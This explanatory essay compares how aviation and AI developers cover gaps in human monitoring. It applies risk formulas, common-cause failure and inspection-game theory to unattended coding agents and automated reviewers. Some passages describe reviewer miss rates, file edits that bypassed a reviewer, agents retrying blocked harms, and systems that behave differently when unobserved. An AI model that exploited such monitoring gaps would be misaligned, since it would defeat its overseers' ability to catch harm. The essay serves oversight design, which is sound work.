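# Safeguards for the moments when a human monitor of an AI steps away

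## Why human monitoring has gaps, and what can cover them

People monitor aircraft, power stations, ships, hospital equipment and a growing number of AI systems so they can step in when something goes wrong. Nobody can do this without a break, because people need food, sleep and the toilet. Their shifts also end, their minds wander, and occasionally one of them collapses at the controls, but the system usually keeps running. Aviation and other hazardous industries have spent decades developing rules and devices to cover these gaps, and the makers of AI systems have begun to add their own.

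Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) lets airline pilots leave the controls during a flight to use the toilet, within limits. Its rule *CAT.OP.MPA.210 Crew members at stations* requires each pilot on duty to be at the assigned station for take-off and landing. At other times a pilot may leave for operational duties or "physiological needs", provided that one suitably qualified pilot stays at the controls.

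A software developer might give an AI agent a long programming job at six in the evening and go home. The agent reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again when the tests fail. It can keep working after the developer shuts the laptop if it runs on a remote server, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can. No colleague takes over the monitoring, and the developer may check in from a phone at nine or not until morning.

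The pilot and the developer are both monitors, people responsible for watching a system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Each has also opened a gap, a period in which the system keeps running while its monitor is absent, asleep, inattentive or between shifts. The pilot's colleague is a compensating control, a measure that replaces some of the protection lost during a gap. The protection is only partial because one pilot alone has nobody to cross-check a decision with. The developer can usually stop a coding agent until morning, whereas the pilot cannot pause an airliner at cruising altitude. A stopped agent is in a safe state, a condition in which a system can stay without a monitor, such as being paused, stopped or limited to reversible actions.

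### Agents, prompts and automated reviewers

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions with tools such as a web browser or a command line (a text window for giving a computer commands). Foster (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Programmers fix an ordinary program's steps before it runs, but an agent generates its steps as it goes, based on its goal and what it encounters, so a developer leaving for the night cannot review its actions beforehand. Foster adds that a continuously running agent acts between human observations, and that the decisions behind a problem may have been made long before anyone notices it.

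A permission prompt is an AI agent's request for a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. In the Manual setting described in Anthropic's guide to *permission modes*, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. An automated reviewer is a separate AI model or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Claude Code has one in its auto mode, now the default for terminal sessions, but Anthropic warns users that this mode does not guarantee safety.

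Once the developer has left, a process that relies on prompts behaves differently from one that relies on a reviewer. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human who works as a gate from one who works as a switch. A gate is a necessary step, without which the process produces nothing. A switch can redirect or stop a process that otherwise runs by default. When the human leaves, a process with a gate halts at the next decision, while a process with a switch continues without that protection.

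Permission prompts are safe when nobody is watching because the agent waits for an answer, but users lose hours to the waiting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a user who must approve every file change and command cannot start a large task and walk away. *Running auto mode in production*, also from Anthropic, adds that once sessions last for hours or run side by side, the person reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic sells the alternative, so it has a reason to stress the inconvenience. Still, an agent that needs an answer every few minutes does need someone present, and a developer who wants to go home will look for a setting that turns the prompts off.

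### Four kinds of gap

Gaps differ in how they arise and in which requirements for oversight they leave unmet. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene to reduce risk. According to the paper, a person who monitors must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person needs the authority, skill and understanding of the situation to act, and a workable intervention must be available. These requirements apply just as well in a cockpit or a hospital ward.

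Planned absences include a pilot's toilet break and a developer's evening at home. The monitor loses the information and the means to act, but knows this in advance and can choose when it happens. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes use of this in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), which recommends that airlines set procedures for giving advance notice of breaks and criteria for when a pilot should stay put, such as during a transfer from one air traffic controller to the next. An agreed nap in the cockpit seat also counts as a planned absence, because the crew has arranged to do without that pilot's attention.

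Handover is the transfer of responsibility and information from one monitor to the next. Someone is always present, can see the instruments and has full authority to act, but the incoming monitor may lack the context to interpret the readings. A nurse ten minutes into a shift can read a patient's blood pressure correctly and not know that it has been falling since noon. More staff would not help much, because the incoming nurse needs the outgoing nurse's understanding of the case and time to absorb it.

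Inattention is harder to see than absence, because the person is in the chair with the information on the screen but fails to notice it. Unintended sleep is the extreme case. The British rule on crew stations treats inattention separately from absence, in a paragraph that requires pilots to stay alert and to use countermeasures when their alertness slips. Gaube and colleagues observe that oversight often involves long stretches of passive monitoring, which people are poorly suited to because they cannot sustain vigilance.

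Users of AI agents can also become inattentive because they have too much to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users pursue their own goals while also granting permissions, checking accuracy and trying to foresee consequences. Users end up approving prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's engineers call approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent still can't proceed without the user's click, but Baum and Laux don't consider this oversight. They argue that an overseer must be prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, and someone who rubber-stamps prompts does neither.

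A monitor who is suddenly incapacitated can neither keep watching nor call for help. EASA considers pilot incapacitation very unlikely, but it is concerned that one pilot could fall ill while the other is in the toilet. The aircraft may then fly on for a long time with nobody monitoring it, so EASA now recommends having a second authorised person in the cockpit throughout the flight. For a developer who works alone, the main difference between going home and suddenly falling ill is that nobody has set up safeguards before the illness.

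A monitor can prepare for a planned absence or a handover by briefing a colleague, finishing a delicate step, or narrowing what the system may do. Nobody knows in advance when inattention or incapacity will begin, so safeguards against them must already be running and must detect the gap before they can cover it. The two also need different responses. A loud alarm can bring back a pilot who was daydreaming but not one who has fainted, so a device meant for incapacity must eventually summon someone else or put the system into a safe state.

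### Six families of control

Compensating controls fall into six families. Each has examples in cockpits or in software.

- A substitute person takes over the watching. When one pilot naps, the UK CAA's *GM1 NCC.GEN.106(d) Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority* has the captain make sure that the other pilot is briefed on the resting pilot's duties.
- Less authority for the system means that it may do fewer things while nobody watches, as in an unsupervised overnight session of the experimental agent *GenericAgent* (2026), whose operating policy excluded payments, external publication and destructive changes.
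- An absence check is a device or routine that tests whether the monitor is present and responsive, and acts if not. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots, a British professional body, recommends contact calls between cockpit and cabin during a nap, with cabin crew who know exactly what to do if an expected call does not come.
- A safe state removes the need for a monitor for a time. When Claude Code asks a server to review an action and gets no verdict back, it denies the action instead of running it unreviewed.
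- A way to recall the monitor shortens the gap. With remote control switched on, Claude Code can send a notification to the user's phone when it needs a decision.
- A catch-up review is the check that a returning monitor makes of what happened during the gap. The coding agent in Qwen's *Session Recap Design* prepares for one by writing a short recap after the user has been away for five minutes.

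An automated reviewer does not fit neatly into this list. Like a substitute, it answers the prompts that a person would have answered, but it only allows or blocks single actions. It has no duty to look after the project and cannot be the person responsible, so for most purposes it is better counted as a way of giving the system less authority.

The families also depend on one another. A recall works only if the monitor can respond and someone has decided what is worth a call. *Controlled rest on the flight deck*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, leaves that decision to the captain, who should define before the nap when the crew ought to interrupt it. An absence check needs something to trigger, usually a substitute or a safe state. The British napping procedure combines several families: a briefed colleague, alarms or cabin-crew checks to make sure that the colleague stays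 awake, and a ban on any step that would normally need a cross-check until the rested pilot resumes duty. The procedure also bars the rested pilot from sole control for a while after waking, because of sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor performance that follow sleep. The gap in monitoring therefore continues after a monitor is recalled, until they are fit to work again.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a concise summary can hide the point at which the decisive action took place, and that the system that acted may also have written the account justifying the action. A developer who catches up in the morning by reading only the agent's recap is exposed to both problems. Reading the changes line by line avoids them but takes much longer.

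### Oversight in real time, later, and in advance

Only some of these controls let a person stop a particular action. Baum and Laux sort corrective oversight by when the person exerts influence. In synchronous oversight, a person watches operations and can intervene at once. In asynchronous oversight, the person reviews logs or audits periodically and changes how the system will behave from then on. In anticipatory oversight, the person sets limits before the system runs. For example, no passenger could correct a car's emergency braking as it happens, but someone can adjust the trigger's sensitivity beforehand.

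Baum and Laux distinguish real-time from later oversight by whether the review happens before or after an output takes effect, regardless of how many hours have passed. Suppose an agent spends the night preparing changes on a separate copy of the software, and nothing goes live until the developer has reviewed them in the morning. That is still real-time oversight in their sense, only with a delay. If the agent publishes the changes at three in the morning, the developer's review is later oversight, and the developer can only repair any damage or learn from what happened.

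A university statistics course offers a typical example of oversight after the fact. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they checked anonymised logs of an AI learning assistant that served 159 students. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor found a bad answer, the student had already received it. The tutors' feedback changed the assistant only once during the study, and they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. This kind of oversight may be tolerable for homework help, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments.

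A substitute, an absence check and a recall keep or restore real-time oversight. A catch-up review is later oversight, unless the system has held its results back. Limits on authority and safe states are oversight in advance, and they are what remains when nobody can be there. Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people stop watching each step, verification moves into permissions, records, checkpoints and means of recovery. They examined 63 public documents on AI agents, 46 of them research papers, to see which of these mechanisms a reader could identify. Tool access was clear in 40 documents, monitoring records in 37, the placement of checkpoints in 6, independence of the validator in 4, and recovery in 2. The sample was hand-picked, and developers may have controls that they do not publish, so the counts measure disclosure, not safety. They do suggest that outsiders can learn far more about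 how to reconstruct an agent's actions than about how to stop or undo them. Shi and DiFranzo hold that a checkpoint should come before the consequence, for example before a payment goes through or a message is sent.

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on limits set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues hold that people must assess an agent's actions while it runs. They argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors, and that nobody can list beforehand every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Baum and Laux think that agents may act too fast and at too large a scale for either real-time or later oversight to work, while limits set in advance remain workable. The first approach offers little help during a gap in monitoring because it depends on the person who has left. Its objection to advance limits is sound, but it applies mostly to limits that try to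 anticipate particular mistakes. Foster proposes that engineers enforce a few important, cruder restrictions through a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent, so that a forbidden action cannot run whatever the agent proposes. Engineers then don't have to prove that the agent will never decide to do something harmful. A rule against deleting the customer database works even if nobody foresaw why the agent would try to delete it, but someone must have thought to protect the database before the monitor left.

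## How to calculate the risk while nobody is watching

An agent is more likely to do damage if it runs unwatched for fourteen hours than for ten minutes. The risk also depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful and how many of those attempts the remaining controls stop. A short formula combines these three factors.

Suppose an agent takes n actions during a gap in monitoring, and each has the same small chance p of doing serious harm. Each action avoids serious harm with probability 1 − p, so all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is very close to exp(−np), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance of at least one serious harm is therefore about 1 − exp(−np). The product np is the average number of seriously harmful actions during the gap.

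A control multiplies np by the fraction of harmful actions it lets through. Safety engineers in the chemical industry do the same calculation. *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000) explains the version in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. An engineer multiplies the frequency of a hazardous event without protection by the probability that the protection fails when needed. If a vessel would burst once in ten years and its shut-off valve fails one time in a hundred, the engineer expects a burst once in a thousand years.

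A developer who goes home at six and comes back at eight the next morning leaves the agent unwatched for fourteen hours. For illustration, if the agent takes 120 actions an hour and 1 in 10,000 of them does serious harm, it takes 1,680 actions in that time (n), and the expected number that do serious harm (np) is 0.168.

| Situation | Harmful actions expected to get through | Chance of at least one |
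|---|---|---|
| 14 hours, no control | 0.168 | 15.5% |
| 14 hours, a person who catches 13.6% | 0.145 | 13.5% |
| 14 hours, an automated reviewer that catches 89% | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| 10 minutes, no control | 0.002 | 0.2% |

The two catch rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compared paid testers with the company's automated reviewer on the same dangerous commands. The rate of harm is invented. Real rates are hard to use in the formula because Anthropic, for example, reports harm per session rather than per action.

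A person who watches all night and catches 13.6% of the harmful actions lowers the risk by only two percentage points. How much a gap in monitoring raises the risk depends on what the absent monitor would have caught. If this person takes a ten-minute break, the risk rises by about 0.03 percentage points. Switching off the reviewer for the same ten minutes, with nobody else checking, would add about 0.18 points.

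People can do much better than this in other settings. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says operators typically fail on one in ten demands for action, and on one in a hundred at best. Its guidance on alarms, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, treats a response to an alarm as reducing risk by a factor of up to ten, and applies stricter standards to any claim of a larger reduction. A person who caught nine harmful actions in ten would bring the overnight risk down to about 1.7%, slightly better than the reviewer. The testers reduced the risk by a factor of less than 1.2. But an alarm alerts a trained operator to a specific problem, whereas a dangerous permission prompt looks much like the harmless ones before it.

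The formula can also underestimate the risk when a control does not see every action. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because some file edits never reached the reviewer. If only 80% of harmful actions reached a reviewer and it caught 89% of those, it would stop 71% of all harmful actions, and the overnight risk would be 4.7% instead of 1.8%.

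An agent's actions also aren't independent of each other, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may attempt the same harm several times in different ways. If the reviewer judged each attempt afresh, three attempts would give the agent about a 30% chance of getting at least one through. Claude Code goes back to asking a person after three blocks in a row, so at night, when nobody is there to answer, it effectively stops.

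### How often to check

Unlike the controls discussed so far, which act before the harm, a periodic check comes after a harmful action has begun, so it has to come before the action becomes irreversible. Suppose the monitor checks every τ minutes and a harmful action becomes irreversible G minutes after it begins. Assume that the check never misses anything and that the action is equally likely to begin at any moment. The wait until the next check is then equally likely to be anything from zero to τ minutes, so the chance of catching the harm in time is G/τ, or 1 if G is longer than τ.

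With a check every 20 minutes and harm that becomes permanent after 5, the chance that a check comes in time is 5/20, or 25%. The monitor finds every harm, but three in four are already permanent by then. In the overnight example, these checks reduce the risk of permanent harm only from 15.5% to 11.8%. To bring it to zero, the developer would need a perfect check every five minutes, or 168 over the night.

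Industrial safety engineers call G the process safety time, which Brown defines as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. If a continuously operating safety function has no backup, IEC 61508 requires its self-tests to find faults fast enough for the plant to reach a safe state within that time. *Process Safety Time*, a definition from the engineering equipment users' association EEMUA, adds that the response must be fast enough under worst-case conditions.

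Responding takes time too. A developer who needs two minutes to read the screen and stop the agent has only three of the five minutes left to notice the problem, which lowers the chance of success from 25% to 15%. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) cites a common rule of thumb that a safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time, and describes the 50% as a judgement about how cautious to be.

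The International Atomic Energy Agency sets its nuclear inspection deadlines similarly, based on how long someone would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) reports that this time ranges from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium.

For an AI agent, G varies just as widely. A sent email or a published password leaves no time for a later check to help. Keeping changes on a separate copy of the software until the morning review lengthens G, but the developer still has to spot the bad changes.

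### Controls that fail together

Multiplying the person's miss rate by the reviewer's gives their combined miss rate only if the person is just as likely to catch the harmful actions that the reviewer misses as any others. In that case, if the person lets through 86.4% of harmful actions and the reviewer 11%, together they would let through 9.5%, for an overnight risk of 1.6%.

Anthropic's counts suggest that the automated reviewer and the human testers do not miss dangerous commands independently. The reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. At their usual rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught 6. Chance alone would rarely produce a shortfall that large. More likely, some dangerous commands look innocent to both people and software. Together, the reviewer and testers missed 10.4% of the dangerous commands, compared with the roughly 9.5% expected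 if their misses were independent. The error from assuming independence is small here because the testers add so little, but it grows when both controls are good.

Engineers call it common-cause failure when one cause disables several components at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for risk analysts describes a simple way to estimate it, called the beta factor model. The model splits a component's failures into a share that affect it alone and a share, β, that affect the whole group. If two backups each fail one time in a hundred, and fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 900. Adding a third backup of the same kind reduces the chance of total failure only to once in 1,000, because the shared cause disables that one too.

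The shared cause may be the same design, manufacturer, environment, service conditions or maintenance. Using equipment that differs in some parts does not always remove it. The Sequoyah nuclear plant had some feedwater pumps driven by electric motors and others by steam turbines, but in 1998 the packing that seals the pumps failed on both types.

People who check one after another can also fail together. THERP, the usual method for estimating this in nuclear plants, raises the second person's error rate when the first has failed. It takes a weighted average of the second person's normal error rate and 100%, giving the 100% a weight of 5% for low dependence, 14% for moderate and 50% for high. If two checkers each normally miss one problem in ten, under high dependence the second would miss 55% of the problems that the first had missed. Together they would miss 5.5% of all problems, compared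 with 1% if they were independent.

Little evidence supports those weights. Yang and Park (2026) note in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the method's creators assigned them without a documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated the weight from the errors of student operators on a reactor simulator and got values from 20% to 100%, depending on the pair of tasks. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures, so the exact values are unreliable. Their formula gives about 62% when applied to Anthropic's counts, but THERP was designed for successive human actions, not for a person paired with software.

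Brown recommends protective layers whose failures do not make one another more likely. This is a reason not to have an AI agent's work reviewed by the same model the agent runs on, since both may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. A developer who checks the work by reading the agent's own summary has a similar problem. Either check is better paired with a password that does not permit deletion, because that restriction works the same way however persuasive the agent's reasoning is.

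### Why unpredictable checks work better

Evenly spaced checks suit accidents, whose timing doesn't depend on when the monitor is away. But someone who can choose when to act will wait for a check to finish and start immediately afterwards. If the monitor checks every 20 minutes and the harm becomes permanent five minutes after a problem starts, the monitor will catch a quarter of accidents in time and none of these deliberate acts.

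Now suppose the checks come at random moments, still 20 minutes apart on average, so that the time since the last one doesn't help predict the next. The chance that a check falls within any given five minutes is 1 − exp(−5/20), about 22%. Random checks are slightly less likely than regular ones to catch an accident, 22% instead of 25%, but they have the same 22% chance of catching someone who chooses when to act. This matters for AI oversight if a system behaves differently when it believes nobody is observing it.

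The mathematics of such contests began with arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for the RAND Corporation, Dresher studied an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a fixed period. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a version in which the other side can count the inspector's visits and wants to break the rules once without getting caught.

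The smallest interesting case has two nights and one inspection. The inspector gains a point for catching a violation, loses a point for missing one, and scores nothing if none takes place. An inspector who always comes on the same night loses a point every time, because the violator acts on the other night.

Tossing a fair coin is better but still wasteful, because the violator can wait out the first night. If the inspector comes that night, the violator can safely act on the second. If not, the violator gives up. The inspector loses half a point on average.

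The best plan is to inspect on the first night with probability one third. A violator who acts that night succeeds two times in three and gets caught one time in three, so the inspector loses a third of a point on average. A violator who waits succeeds only if the inspector has already used the inspection, so the inspector again loses a third of a point on average. The inspector should usually save the inspection because it deters the violator only until it is used.

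Von Stengel's general formula shows the benefit of randomising over a longer period. With seven inspections in a fourteen-hour night divided into hours, an inspector who randomises in the best way loses 0.17 points on average, on the same scoring. One who makes seven inspections on a known timetable loses the full point, because seven hours are always uninspected.

It also helps if the violator can't see the inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger measure how long a violation goes undetected when there is one inspection during a period and a thorough one at the end. If the violator can see the first inspection and react to it, the inspector can at best limit the expected delay to half the period, or seven hours of a fourteen-hour night. If that inspection is invisible and randomly timed, the expected delay falls to 1/e of the period, a little over five hours. Diamond solved this case in *Minimax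 Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982). The inspection becomes more likely as the night goes on, but never happens in the last 37% of it, because the morning check will soon find any violation that starts that late.

The inspector does not have to keep the odds of an inspection secret. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes how an inspector can announce a strategy and commit to it. The inspector announces only the probabilities, and a device that the other side can verify, such as a roulette wheel, picks the times. Announcing the strategy makes a difference when even a caught violation is bad for the inspector, as it would be for a developer who would much rather have no attempted sabotage at all. Von Stengel proves that the other side then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, and breaks them freely once the inspector has run out. As an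 extension, he proposes fixing the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number. For the overnight agent, that would mean random checks with no nightly quota, so there would never be a last check to wait for.

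## Aviation rules for a pilot who leaves the cockpit or sleeps

Random checks suit a system that needs only occasional monitoring. An airliner needs a pilot at the controls for the whole flight, so aviation regulators first specify who must stay there.

The European Union rule CAT.OP.MPA.210 lets one pilot leave during the cruise while a qualified colleague stays at the controls. Airlines across the EU follow it, and the British rule copies it. The rule doesn't limit the length of the break or require anyone to take the absent pilot's place. Wired-Gov's *Factsheet on EU security measures in civil airliners*, from March 2015, confirms that no European rule required a cabin crew member to enter the cockpit during a pilot's break.

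The same UK CAA rule lets the captain organise controlled rest if a pilot on duty becomes unexpectedly tired and the workload permits. One pilot takes a short, agreed nap in the cockpit seat, under a set procedure, while the other flies. The airline may not count the nap towards the pilot's rest period or use it to justify a longer duty.

### The two-person recommendation

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. Three days later, EASA's *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times (a two-person rule), or find other measures that dealt equally well with the risk. EASA called the recommendation temporary because French investigators were still at work. The people an airline may admit to the cockpit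 include the operating crew, inspectors and anyone else its operations manual permits, according to the UK CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.135 Admission to the flight crew compartment*.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, objected in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016). It argued that somebody with no operational knowledge would not recognise a collision warning or an emergency descent, let alone deal with one. It also warned that the cockpit door would open more often or for longer, that passengers would see the preparations, and that cabin crew on temporary contracts might have passed weaker background checks than the pilots they were joining. ECA wanted regulators to rely on medical checks and on peer support programmes, in which pilots help troubled colleagues early.

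Some airlines already called a cabin crew member to the cockpit during pilots' breaks because, on aircraft without a door camera or a remote lock, someone had to check who was outside and let the returning pilot in while the other pilot stayed seated.

EASA surveyed opinion between January and March 2016 and received answers from 3,784 people and organisations in 56 countries. Individual pilots supplied 86% of the answers, so EASA also analysed a subset of 268 that included all the responding airlines, authorities and trade associations but only a sample of individuals. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports that 165 of the 268 considered the recommendation ineffective or inappropriate, 81 supported it and 22 had no opinion. The most common objections concerned security, followed by new safety risks, stress and extra work for cabin crew, and distraction. Respondents most often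 proposed better medical and psychological checks as an alternative, and some wanted a toilet inside the cockpit so that pilots would not need to leave to use one.

EASA warned that the respondents might not represent the industry. The survey also recorded opinions about a measure less than a year old and could not show whether the measure had prevented or caused any incidents.

On 21 July 2016, EASA (2016) replaced the recommendation with a looser one that let each airline assess the risk of leaving a pilot alone and decide for itself. EASA asked airlines to consider their psychological and security screening, the stability of pilots' employment, access to psychological support, and management's ability to deal with psychological and social risks. These factors all bear on whether a pilot might crash the aircraft on purpose, but doing well on them would not protect an airline against a lone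 pilot fainting.

On 18 May 2026, EASA reinstated its preference for keeping two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, this time mainly because a pilot might become incapacitated. It cited four serious events since 2012, including a Lufthansa flight in 2024 on which the co-pilot lost consciousness while alone in the cockpit. An EU-funded research project had also found that the reinforced doors that protect pilots from hijackers are dangerous when the pilot inside is incapacitated.

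EASA answered the objection that a second person brings new risks by citing the experience of the United States, China and Japan, which require two people, and of some European airlines that had kept the policy voluntarily. It concluded that any added risks did not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. EASA published no incident counts, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. The change of purpose makes the recommendation easier to defend, because a flight attendant who might not understand or stop a pilot bent on crashing can still open the door when a pilot collapses.

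### A second person who need not fly

The second person may be a flight attendant with more than a year's experience at the airline. EASA also accepts a third pilot, a flight engineer, an air marshal or a loadmaster (who supervises cargo), with suitable training. It advises against sending a senior member of the cabin crew, because that person has to manage the cabin in an emergency.

In 2016, EASA described the second person's main task as opening the door for the returning pilot. The 2026 bulletin adds the tasks of preventing distractions to the pilot and interference with the controls, and knowing when and how to raise the alarm. If the pilot collapses, the second person alerts the cabin. If fire breaks out in the cabin, the cabin crew must be able to alert the cockpit. The flight attendant can therefore notice that the pilot is incapacitated and have the other pilot called back from the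 toilet, but only that pilot can take over flying.

This arrangement depends on somebody noticing that the pilot is unwell. EASA wants training in how to respond to "obvious pilot incapacitation", which would cover a pilot who slumps forward. If a confused pilot sits upright and answers slowly, a flight attendant might not notice the problem for some time.

The rest of the bulletin prepares the cockpit and the crew for the break:

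- Only suitably qualified flight crew may sit in a pilot's seat. Anyone else should use another seat or stand where they cannot knock the controls.
- Besides transfers between air traffic controllers, the moments when EASA suggests that no pilot should leave include compulsory reporting points and clearance limits, the points beyond which a crew has no permission to continue.
- Airlines should also settle how the lone pilot sets up the cockpit, including the headset, the autopilot, automatic thrust and a seat belt with an upper-body restraint. The restraint would help to keep an unconscious pilot off the controls.
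- A flight attendant who takes on the duty should learn about cockpit communication, distraction, oxygen masks and emergency equipment. All pilots should receive instruction in the procedure too.

Calling a flight attendant to the cockpit leaves one fewer in the cabin, and EASA asks airlines to assess that risk as well. The recommendation covers large commercial aircraft with a secure cockpit door, but not ferry flights, aircraft with no spare cockpit seat, or flights with fewer than two cabin crew.

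It remains voluntary because EASA did not think the danger justified a binding safety directive. A national authority may also let an airline leave one pilot alone if it shows an equivalent level of safety in a documented risk assessment. The airline has to consider its door procedures, how much of the flying the automation can do, and how well the aircraft tolerates accidental control inputs. Good psychological screening would no longer be strong evidence on its own.

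### How controlled rest works

During controlled rest, both pilots are in the cockpit but only one is awake. The Fatigue Countermeasures Working Group (2018), made up of airline fatigue managers, pilots' unions and researchers, reviewed 21 operators' procedures in *Controlled Rest on the Flight Deck: A Resource for Operators*. The procedures differ in detail but follow much the same order. On a night flight due to begin its descent at 05:00, the latest possible nap might run as follows, allowing five minutes for the second briefing.

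| Time | What the crew does |
|---|---|
| 03:15 to 03:25 | Both pilots brief each other and take any toilet breaks |
| 03:25 to 04:05 | One pilot rests while the other flies, calling the cabin crew at 03:45 |
| 04:05 to 04:25 | The rested pilot recovers and takes no part in flying or briefings |
| 04:25 to 04:30 | Both pilots hold a second briefing and scan the switches |
| 05:00 | The descent begins |

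The pilots first tell each other honestly how alert they are and agree who should rest. The working group advises napping soon after one pilot feels the need, before the other gets sleepy too. Pilots can rest only during cruise, when the workload is low, so the crew considers the weather, fuel, nearby traffic and the state of the equipment. At least one autopilot must work and stay engaged through the nap and the recovery period.

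The briefing covers the route, fuel, planned duties, when to wake the resting pilot and the reasons for doing so earlier. Toilet breaks come before the nap because the awake pilot may not leave the seat for any reason, according to IFALPA. The resting pilot fastens the harness and moves the seat back, away from the controls. Eye masks and earplugs are allowed, but the working group would not allow reading or films, which do not restore performance as sleep does.

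IFALPA limits the rest to 40 minutes. The UK CAA allows 45 minutes, which it expects to include about 30 minutes of sleep. The procedures in the working group's review set limits between 30 and 45 minutes. Keeping the nap short reduces the chance of deep sleep and the sleep inertia that follows it.

While one pilot sleeps, the other is the only monitor and may also be tired. Under one procedure, the awake pilot calls the cabin crew about every 20 minutes at night and every 30 by day. Other airlines chose intervals from 10 to 45 minutes. With a 20-minute interval, a pilot who dozes off just after a call can leave the aircraft unmonitored for nearly 20 minutes before the cabin crew has reason to worry. IFALPA also wants an alert when the rest period is due to end, in case both pilots are asleep.

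After waking, the rested pilot needs at least 20 minutes to recover. During that time, the UK CAA bars this pilot only from sole control, while the working group rules out all flight duties and briefings. The group notes that the procedure recommended by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, leaves out the recovery period.

A second briefing then covers whatever changed during the nap, and the pilots scan every switch before the rested pilot resumes duty. Crews at one airline lost radio contact several times because they had switched from speakers to headphones to keep the cockpit quiet, then failed to reset the speakers correctly. The briefing and the scan bring the returning monitor up to date, and the scan does not depend on the other pilot's memory.

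The working group wants all of this finished 30 minutes before the descent, so the sequence needs about an hour and 45 minutes of cruising. The UK CAA requires only the nap to end by then, so the recovery can take up 20 of the last 30 minutes. India's regulator bans controlled rest on flights shorter than three hours.

### Cross-checks, early waking and reports

Two pilots normally cross-check important steps. For example, one enters a new route in the flight computer, and the other confirms it before the aircraft follows it. While one pilot sleeps, nobody can check the other's work, so the napping procedure bans steps that need a cross-check. In the example above, the ban lasts from 03:25 to 04:30 because it includes the recovery period. ICAO advises crews to schedule the routine ones before or after the rest.

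The rest ends if the awake pilot has to switch off the autopilot. A malfunction or an emergency is also a reason to wake the other pilot, and the captain can end the rest at any time. A pilot who has just woken may not be able to help, so the one who was awake keeps control until both agree that the other is alert enough. One pilot may therefore have to manage the first minutes of an emergency almost alone.

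IFALPA asks for a fatigue report after every controlled rest to help find schedules that exhaust crews, since the nap is meant for unexpected tiredness. When one airline learned that more than 20% of its pilots were napping on a daytime long-haul route, it added another pilot to the crew. EASA's *FAQ n.47640* says that if pilots called in from standby often need controlled rest, the airline's standby system may be keeping them awake too long.

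Crews do not always follow the steps. One operator told researchers that its procedure took a lot of work, including informing the head of the cabin crew and having them check on the awake pilot, and that "most of the time, the procedure is not followed properly". Another said that some pilots slept past the 40-minute limit. In 2011, a pilot on a Canadian flight overslept, skipped the recovery period and then caused the aircraft to pitch sharply.

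These reports come from individual operators and do not show how often crews depart from the procedure. Still, the first operator's crews were skipping the step that would reveal whether both pilots were asleep. Cabin calls are a nuisance on every flight but rarely useful, so experience gives crews little reason to value them. The working group suggests having pilots help write the procedure and explaining the reason for each step. Only 15 of the 21 operators surveyed gave any training in controlled rest.

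### The American ban

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not authorise naps in the cockpit seat on airline flights, although the US Air Force and Coast Guard permit them. The FAA considered allowing these naps, called controlled rest, when it wrote its current duty rules (Part 117), but left them out. *Study Says 77% Of Airline Pilots Fall Asleep In The Cockpit* (Leff, 2026) reports that the FAA wanted more evidence first. The ban was still in place in late October 2026, when Leff cited a 2024 field study in which pilots who took controlled rest reacted faster before the descent.

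Supporters of controlled rest reply that pilots nap anyway. The working group cites American surveys in which 56% of regional airline crew and 39% of corporate pilots had been on a flight where one pilot arranged to take a nap. In a 1991 study of long-haul crews, three pilots, 11% of the group, napped in the cockpit. Their naps lasted 10 to 130 minutes and averaged 46.

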